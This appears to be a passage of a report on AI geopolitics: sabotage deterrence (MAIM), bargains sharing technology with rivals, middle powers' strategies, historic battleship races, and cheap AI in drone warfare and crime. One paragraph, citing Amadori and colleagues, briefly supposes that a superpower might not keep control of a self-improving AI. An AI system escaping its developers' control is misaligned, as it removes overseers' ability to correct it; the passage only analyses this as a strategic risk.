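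A state can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, but China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Officials could also miss a new method that needs few chips. DeepSeek's reasoning model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Either side may also strike first if it fears that the other is about to.

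Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposal includes a usable limit, fully autonomous AI research by many AI systems. They say such a project would take months or years to reach superintelligence by most projections, so rivals would have time to react. They add that a threat can work without an exact limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be.

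Events in 2026 make that limit look harder to apply. Claude's growing share of the research at Anthropic suggests that full automation might arrive gradually. METR's staff disagreed about some of their findings even though they had access to the company's internal data. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less, although it might not need to be certain before acting.

A government also has to believe that superintelligence is possible. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many officials would dismiss it as science fiction until they had concrete evidence. But the researchers think a state might risk nuclear war if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

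### Would the threat stop a determined leader?

The leader can threaten to respond to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear strategy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer to risk American domination than to risk nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this threat by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress.

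Hendrycks and Khoja reject this comparison with nuclear deterrence because under MAIM the follower disables the leader's project before it becomes dangerous, rather than punishing the leader after an attack. The follower need not admit responsibility. This addresses the worry that nobody could identify the saboteur, but not the worry that the leader would retaliate against the most likely suspect.

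Critics at RAND, including Iskander Rehman, also argue that a leader facing sabotage may as well attempt its project, because giving it up means losing the same thing sabotage would take. Suppose the project costs 10 and would be worth 100. If sabotage stops it 80% of the time, the expected return is still 20, twice the cost. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to make the attempt unprofitable, unless it also caused the leader other losses.

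Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would. A leader would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would give rivals reason to escalate. They also say that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence, because threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push the leader towards safer ones. This claim is weaker than the original prediction that no state would attempt to dominate, but more plausible.

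The framework works best when everyone's data centres are easy to attack, but that weak security also lets spies and criminals steal models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja think states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models.

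Other proposals would make attacks less useful instead of easier. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War to argue for making America's AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances as well as resilience. Resilience would weaken the followers' threat to attack, so this approach depends more heavily on persuading them that the leader will not dominate them. Resilience might also help followers compete, since RAND suggests that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes.

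No government has openly adopted MAIM, which would mean accepting that rivals may sabotage a project they fear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, recommends almost the reverse. It calls the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI a significant gap, and it recommends threatening to respond with measures such as sanctions, which would help the leader deter its followers.

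Much of the case for sabotage also disappears if superintelligence would not let the leader dominate its rivals. In a paper for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures, even against a superintelligent opponent. A follower that believed him would have less reason to attack and could accept being behind. An unsure follower might still attack in a crisis, so the leader gains from reassuring its rivals even if their fears are mistaken.

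### Paying a rival to stay out

Instead of making threats, the leader could share some of its technology if the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. Stafford and Trager modelled this bargain in a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear power.

In the model, two states can pay for research in every period. Each discovery is useful in itself and might also be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, the race resumes.

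A follower that is far enough behind will give up on its own if ordinary discoveries are worth little. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. In one of their examples, discoveries are worth too much for this to happen. Each one brings a follower 0.45 per period forever, which is worth 8.55 today after discounting. A period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, so the expected benefit is about 3.4. Research costs 1, plus an expected 0.25 in accidents, so it is worthwhile even for a follower with no chance of winning, and no lead would make that follower stop.

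A bargain may still be possible, but only at certain distances. The table continues the same example, with a large penalty for losing the race. The chances of winning follow from the paper's numbers.

| Follower's distance behind | Its chance of winning an open race | Would it accept the bargain? | Would the leader keep to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Yes | Yes |
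| 3 discoveries | 17% | Yes | No |

A follower one step behind would rather try to win. When the follower is three steps behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Both prefer the bargain only when the gap is two steps, a pattern Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. With different numbers, the bargain can work at a wider range of distances or at none.

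Higher stakes can make agreement easier. If losing the race would be only a quarter as bad for the follower or the leader as in this example, the two can't reach an agreement at any distance, because the leader isn't worried enough about losing to share anything.

Sharing technology can also work when payments cannot. If the leader pays the follower to do no research, the leader pulls further ahead until it no longer fears a race and stops paying. The follower can foresee this, so it resumes research before it falls too far behind to compete. That gives the leader less reason to pay, and the agreement may never start. A follower that receives technology instead stays close enough to punish the leader for breaking the agreement.

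The bargain can sometimes hold even when inspection is imperfect. If the breakthrough is probably far away, or accidents are likely or very harmful, a follower would gain little from secret research and could lose a steady supply of technology. In other cases the follower would cheat, and a leader that expected this would not share its technology.

### The nuclear bargain as a test

Stafford and Trager test their idea on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a large increase in the number of nuclear powers within a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union then drafted a treaty to prevent this, but countries without the bomb objected to forgoing a weapon that others would keep. The final version promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

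The negotiations fit the Goldilocks effect reasonably well. The superpowers made concessions because several countries could have built a bomb within about ten years, and most of those countries were still far enough from one to value the help. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and each built nuclear weapons. Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty opened for signature, so it had little reason to stop. But all three faced hostile neighbours, which may explain their choice better than how close they were to a bomb.

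Historians disagree about how much the offer of technology mattered. Swango (2014), whom Stafford and Trager discuss, denies that the treaty was meant as such a trade, because the United States was not committed to helping countries that signed, and it helped some that had not. American and Soviet promises of military protection also reduced their allies' need for a bomb. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons. India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 test. After that, most major suppliers required countries to accept safeguards against proliferation, and Gibbons (2020) finds that the prospect of nuclear technology persuaded some to join the treaty.

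The same bargain would be harder to make for AI. Inspectors can check whether a power station's fuel is being diverted to bombs, but a general-purpose AI model that writes useful software may also help design the next model or attack a computer network. The leader could share older models and safety methods, but it would need a way to stop the follower from using them to continue the race.

### Has being behind weakened China's effort?

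In 2026, the US government has mostly tried to keep China behind, though not consistently. It restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but it had also relaxed some controls, for instance by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But as Rendall and colleagues note, neither country has imposed secrecy and controls like those of the nuclear race.

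In 2017, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it has not abandoned that goal. In August 2025, it published a plan to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new devices by 2027. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan beginning in 2026 called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies that China has trouble buying abroad.

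China has also been willing to accept worse technology in the short term. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. A company that cared only about its next model would have wanted the chip, but a government that expects foreign supplies to be unreliable may prefer to create a market for domestic chips, even if its developers fall further behind for a while.

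China does not look discouraged, but this does not prove that it is racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that China's public statements and behaviour do not suggest such a race, and that American companies and officials have done much to create the story of one. The evidence is mixed, since Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as his company's goal in September 2025. Beijing could also have plans it does not publish. But if China mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy and depend less on foreign suppliers, an American lead of several months gives it little reason to stop.

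China then resembles the follower in Stafford and Trager's example, which continues its research because ordinary discoveries are valuable even if it cannot win. Tighter American controls could slow such a follower without making it quit. They could also make the United States less willing to offer a bargain, because it would be less afraid of being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may begin to race for superintelligence because it believes the United States is already doing so.

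## How do smaller states and non-state groups compete when they cannot lead?

Most countries will never train one of the world's best AI models, but most do not measure themselves against the United States or China. Pakistan compares itself with India, and Greece with Turkey. If a government mainly wants to keep up with its neighbour, a leader's advantage has little bearing on how much it should spend. The government can also buy or copy what the leaders make, so their progress may even give it better weapons for competing with that neighbour.

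### Battleships for South America

Brazil, Argentina and Chile had no hope of matching the British navy in 1907, and none of them could build a modern battleship. They bought seven from foreign shipyards anyway. Brazil's navy had fallen behind those of its two neighbours, and coffee and rubber sales had given its government money to spend. According to *The 'Loose Dreadnoughts'* (Erhart, 2019), Brazil hoped the ships' prestige would help make it the leading power in the region.

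| Buyer | Ships | Builder | Approximate price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | *Minas Geraes*, *São Paulo* | Armstrong and Vickers, Britain | £1.8 million each | Joined the navy in 1910 |
| Brazil | *Rio de Janeiro* | Armstrong, Britain | £2.7 million | Brazil sold it to the Ottoman Empire in 1913, and Britain took it in 1914 |
| Argentina | *Rivadavia*, *Moreno* | Fore River and New York Shipbuilding, United States | £2.2 million each | Joined the navy in 1914 and 1915 |
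| Chile | *Almirante Latorre*, *Almirante Cochrane* | Armstrong, Britain | Over £2 million each | Britain bought both during the war and sold the first back in 1920 |

Argentina feared that Brazil could blockade the River Plate and ruin its export trade. In 1908, its foreign minister planned to demand one of Brazil's two unfinished ships and to threaten an invasion of Rio de Janeiro if Brazil refused. The plan leaked and he had to resign, but the Argentine Congress voted for new battleships that December. Chile then ordered its own to match Argentina's.

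The buyers also learned from their suppliers. Argentina invited 15 shipyards to submit designs, rejected every design, put the best ideas into a new set of requirements, and then repeated the process. British shipbuilders complained that this spread their methods around the world.

Britain could have objected to the sales, but its admiralty largely favoured them because foreign orders paid for more shipbuilding capacity. The minister in charge of the navy told Parliament that even a resale to another country would not matter, since Britain was so far ahead. A leader that feels secure may therefore make a regional race easier.

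The race slowed when the buyers ran short of money. Argentina's two ships cost nearly a fifth of its government's yearly income. In Brazil, sailors seized the new battleships in 1910 in a revolt against flogging, and coffee and rubber prices later fell. The First World War ended the race by cutting off the supply of ships. Britain kept Chile's ships for its own navy, but Argentina received both of its battleships because it had ordered them from the neutral United States.

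### Why a distant leader changes so little

The contest model from earlier also applies to two neighbours that cannot win the main prize of 100. Suppose they compete for regional influence worth 20, and each unit of effort reduces a neighbour's own payoff by 1. Each supplies 5 units and expects a net payoff of 5. The leader does not appear in the calculation, so doubling its lead would not change their effort.

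If a foreign supplier halves the cost of effort for one neighbour, that neighbour's chance of winning rises to two-thirds and its expected profit to 8.9, while the other's expected profit falls to 2.2. Each therefore has a strong reason to find a supplier first. If both find one, each puts in twice as much effort for the same money, and their odds are the same as before. Cheap technology from a leader can thus produce a larger arms race in which neither side gains.

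### What middle powers are trying

Middle powers also have to worry about the leaders themselves. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, the United States and China have around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and produced 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. The table gives an example of each main response. The sums are not directly comparable because some are public spending and others are company pledges.

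| Response | Case | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Build national models | South Korea's programme for domestic developers | 530 billion won (about $390 million) |
| Host data centres | Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi | 1 gigawatt, on a site planned for 5 |
| Align with a leader | Britain's 2025 technology deal with the United States | £31 billion promised by American companies |
| Hedge between leaders | Singapore's national AI strategy | $743 million |
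| Pool resources | The European Union's planned "gigafactories" for AI | €20 billion, with about 100,000 advanced chips at each site |
| Press for international limits | Joint statement of October 2026 | 20 countries and the EU, with no budget |

### National models and data centres

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in its own interests. This does not necessarily require a frontier model. Canada, for example, has concentrated on its shortage of computing power. Chatham House describes Canada's plans for public supercomputers and a fund to help pay for compute.

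In 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build domestic AI models. In January 2026, it dropped one of the best-known, Naver, partly because Naver's model reused a component from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Building everything from scratch costs more, but a country that borrows parts may find it hard to call the result independent. The program's entire budget would cover only about four days of Anthropic's recent compute spending.

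A state with land and electricity can instead invite foreign companies to build data centres. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers their best bargaining position, since an energy shortage could hold back even the United States by 2030. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold air, which lowers cooling costs.

A state that hosts a data centre does not necessarily control the computing. An American company may own the chips, and the American government can refuse licences for more. Data centres are also targets, and *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) points to Iranian strikes on those in the Gulf. A host has the most leverage while the leader still needs somewhere to build, because a finished building is hard to move and the host then needs the leader's chips to keep it useful.

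### Choosing one leader or keeping two

Aligning with the United States seemed to be working in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic gave governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to its Mythos model. Less than two weeks later, the American order that made Claude Fable unavailable for three weeks also cut off all foreign access to Mythos (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The government later lifted the restriction.

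According to Leicht (2026) in *The Moonshot*, officials wanted to shut down Fable because of domestic cybersecurity fears, and used export controls because they were the quickest tool available. He finds it especially telling that the order was not aimed at America's allies. If he is right, loyalty to the United States could not have protected an ally. Chatham House warns that alignment is "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able to provide access". It advises states to write guarantees of access into their agreements and keep enough technical staff to switch systems if the terms get worse.

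Britain's experience suggests that written agreements are of limited help. The United States suspended work on its technology deal with Britain in December 2025 during a wider trade dispute.

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori and colleagues (2025) consider a more extreme version, in which AI automates its own research and gives one superpower control over everyone else. They call allying with a superpower in that world a "Vassal's Wager", which pays off only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and then chooses to respect its ally's independence. If each of these had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the wager would pay off 41% of the time, and an ally that lost it would have no way to object.

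A state can reduce this dependence by dealing with both superpowers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align on some issues but not others, and try to mediate between competing rules. Singapore's national programme has also used technology from both superpowers, building early versions of its Southeast Asian language models partly on Meta's Llama, then using Alibaba's Qwen for a version released in late 2025.

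The Atlas Institute (2025) says Singapore gave up on self-sufficiency and chose the parts of the industry where it could be useful. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that groups of middle powers could get better terms by credibly threatening to switch suppliers. India, France and Japan, for example, could combine Indian engineers, French low-carbon electricity and Japanese hardware.

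The threat to switch is credible only if the alternative is good enough. Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open ones the *frontier premium*. A state that loses access to Claude can use an open-weight model with little loss if the premium is small, but if it is large and progress is fast, switching would mostly harm the state itself. The November chip rule also covers Singapore, so hedging has not spared the country from American controls.

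### Pooling money and using chokepoints

Leicht thinks a state that truly needs independence has to build frontier models, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". Building them would cost allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary of an interview with Leicht. That is $125 billion a year, slightly more than the average yearly cost of Anthropic's five largest computing contracts. Several rich countries could afford this together, but they would be paying for one competitor that might not reach the frontier.

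They would also have to agree on who ran it. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* proposes something like a private company, with large amounts of compute, highly paid engineers and little political interference. Each government would appoint one person to deal with it. This would avoid the delays of a committee, but voters might dislike spending billions on a company their own government could barely direct.

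Leicht expects the United States to resist with tariffs, limits on intelligence sharing, or a ban on chip exports. The allies could reply by restricting the equipment that American chip production needs, such as machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Winter-Levy and his co-authors also favour investing in such chokepoints, which they consider useful in almost every future they examine.

Amadori and colleagues are more doubtful. They accept that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme, but expect superpowers to build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". Those years would still give the three countries a good deal of leverage, since leads in AI are measured in months. A threat that lasted four years would cover the whole of Leicht's project. But using it once would encourage the United States to replace the supplier sooner. ASML's machines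 also contain important American parts, so each side could hurt the other.

Forethought, a research group, proposes a gentler plan in which allies of the United States offer it their help and ask for a share of the benefits in return. The United States needs that help and cannot be sure of beating China. The allies' bargain would be weakest if the American lead became overwhelming, which is also when they would need it most.

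Others would pool money for something cheaper than a frontier language model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends industrial AI for regulated fields such as transport and health care, where customers care about control and reliability as well as price. American platforms are less entrenched there, though China is already strong in robotics. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most uses, so countries such as Britain and Canada should concentrate on deploying them.

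Rapid adoption does not solve the problem by itself, as the Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* explains. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems gives their owners power over it, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, concludes that no state outside the two superpowers can secure every layer of the technology, and that these states can only choose between forms of "managed dependency". On present evidence, that seems right for nearly all of them. Leicht's project, which nobody has funded, is the main exception.

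### Asking the leaders to stop

Middle powers can also try to limit the race. In October 2026, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led it, and Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, but Britain did not. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the statement "just a call to action", although it may help the signatories learn to work together.

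*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement that middle powers could start without the superpowers. Their strongest tool may be access to their markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a country with no frontier developer cannot regulate how companies create models but can set conditions for their use within its borders. It also reports Leicht's objection that such rules never constrained frontier developers much and are now counterproductive. A developer can ignore a small market, and if it can use its best model for its own research, it can keep racing without foreign customers.

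### Cheap AI in the war in Ukraine

Military competition often needs much less computing power than frontier research. Russia and Ukraine both attack with small drones that a pilot steers by video, and they jam each other's radio links. AI can help with the last part of the flight. Once the pilot selects a target, a small computer on the drone tracks the target's image and steers towards it even if the signal fails.

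In a Center for Strategic and International Studies study of Ukraine's autonomous weapons, Bondar (2025) reported that this kind of guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Watling and Reynolds (2025), of the British defence institute RUSI, found that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, so up to 40% reached them with ordinary methods, which would make the AI's contribution much smaller than Bondar's figures suggest. Neither set of figures comes from a controlled test, and skilled crews may have received the best equipment.

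Price matters too. In 2025, the American defence department agreed to pay the company Auterion about $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, or roughly $1,500 each. At that price, an ordinary drone that costs $500 would cost $2,000 with a kit.

| Drone | Assumed hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, near the middle of Bondar's range | 15% | $3,300 |
| Ordinary, near the middle of the RUSI range | 30% | $1,700 |
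| With AI guidance | 75% | $2,700 |

Based on the RUSI figures, the kit makes each hit more expensive, but it could still be worth buying because Ukraine is short of trained pilots and some targets would be out of reach without it.

Ukraine also uses AI to search drone video for vehicles. Its defence ministry has said that one system detects 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, but the figure does not show how many detections were mistaken, repeated or already known to soldiers. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones. Its security service said that AI guided some of them when they lost their signal and that the attack hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that it hit about 20. The attack clearly damaged valuable aircraft, but it is unknown how much of the damage depended on AI.

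Chip controls have not kept this technology from Russia. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone that used an Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made computer board to help choose targets. Sanctions may raise the price of such parts, but a drone needs only one small chip, compared with many thousands of large ones for a frontier training run.

Ukraine faces another kind of dependence. In 2022, its sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships in Crimea because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. Gupta notes that Ukraine could not compel him to do so. Even if a supplier cannot control the software already installed on a weapon, it can have great power over the weapon if it runs the network the weapon needs.

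### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan resemble the South American navies more closely, because they too buy much of their equipment abroad. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that China supplied 81% of Pakistan's arms imports in 2020–2024, while India bought mainly from Russia, France and Israel. Both also have their own military AI programmes. India set up a defence AI agency in 2019, with a planned budget of about $12 million a year, and Pakistan's air force opened an AI centre in 2020.

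During four days of fighting in May 2025, India and Pakistan used drones heavily against each other. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in one night and that the wreckage suggested a Turkish design. Pakistan said it had shot down 77 Israeli-made drones launched by India. Neither count has been independently confirmed.

The Israeli Harop, which India uses, can circle an area and dive at a radar when it detects the radar's signal. It is highly automated, but it long predates today's language models, so it is poor evidence of a new AI race. An Indian general later said that AI tools had helped combine information from many sensors with 94% accuracy. This is the army's own figure, and it is unclear what counted as accurate.

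The rivalry between India and Pakistan does not depend on either country catching up with the leaders. India prepares for a possible war with China as well as with Pakistan, so Chinese progress may lead India to buy more, and Pakistan may then respond to India. South America's battleship race spread in much the same way. Brazil started it, Argentina ordered battleships in response, and Chile then responded to Argentina.

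### Criminals and armed groups

Non-state groups have even less need to lead. A criminal needs only a model that makes fraud or hacking easier. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Another was selling ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought this person could not have built it without AI. The company closed the accounts, but it can report only the misuse it detects.

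Open-weight models are harder to withdraw. In July 2025, Ukraine's government cybersecurity team described malware that requested instructions from one of Alibaba's open-weight models through an online service. The team suspected Russian military hackers, but criminals could rent the same model. Someone who runs a copy on private hardware has no account that a company could close.

There is less evidence about armed groups. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps websites remove extremist material, reported in 2023 that it had found more than 5,000 AI-generated items in extremist channels. Making propaganda is much easier than planning an attack, so these items do not show that AI has made such groups better at fighting. Many armed groups also use commercial drones, but most of these drones do not need advanced AI.

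### Could a leader stop these contests by withholding access?

A leader can keep its newest hacking model away from criminals and small states, but the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks suggests that open-weight models would catch up in about four to seven months. That time is useful if defenders get the model first and use it to fix their software. Withholding the model does little to limit capabilities that open-weight models already have, and almost nothing to stop drone guidance that runs on a cheap chip.

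Withholding works better when the buyer needs something large that few suppliers can make. A ban on advanced chips could prevent a middle power from building a frontier model, much as the First World War kept Chile from getting its battleships on time. But if China will sell what the United States won't, the buyer may change suppliers. A ban that affects only one of two neighbours also helps the other, which could make the weaker side more anxious to arm.

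A leader may have more success by treating both sides alike. In 1902, Britain helped Argentina and Chile agree to limit their navies and sell the warships they had on order. In 1951, the United States sold two cruisers each to Argentina, Brazil and Chile, and Argentina stopped insisting on a fleet as large as the other two combined. Both agreements concerned ships, which neighbours could count, but rivals would find it much harder to check how many drones had just received new software.
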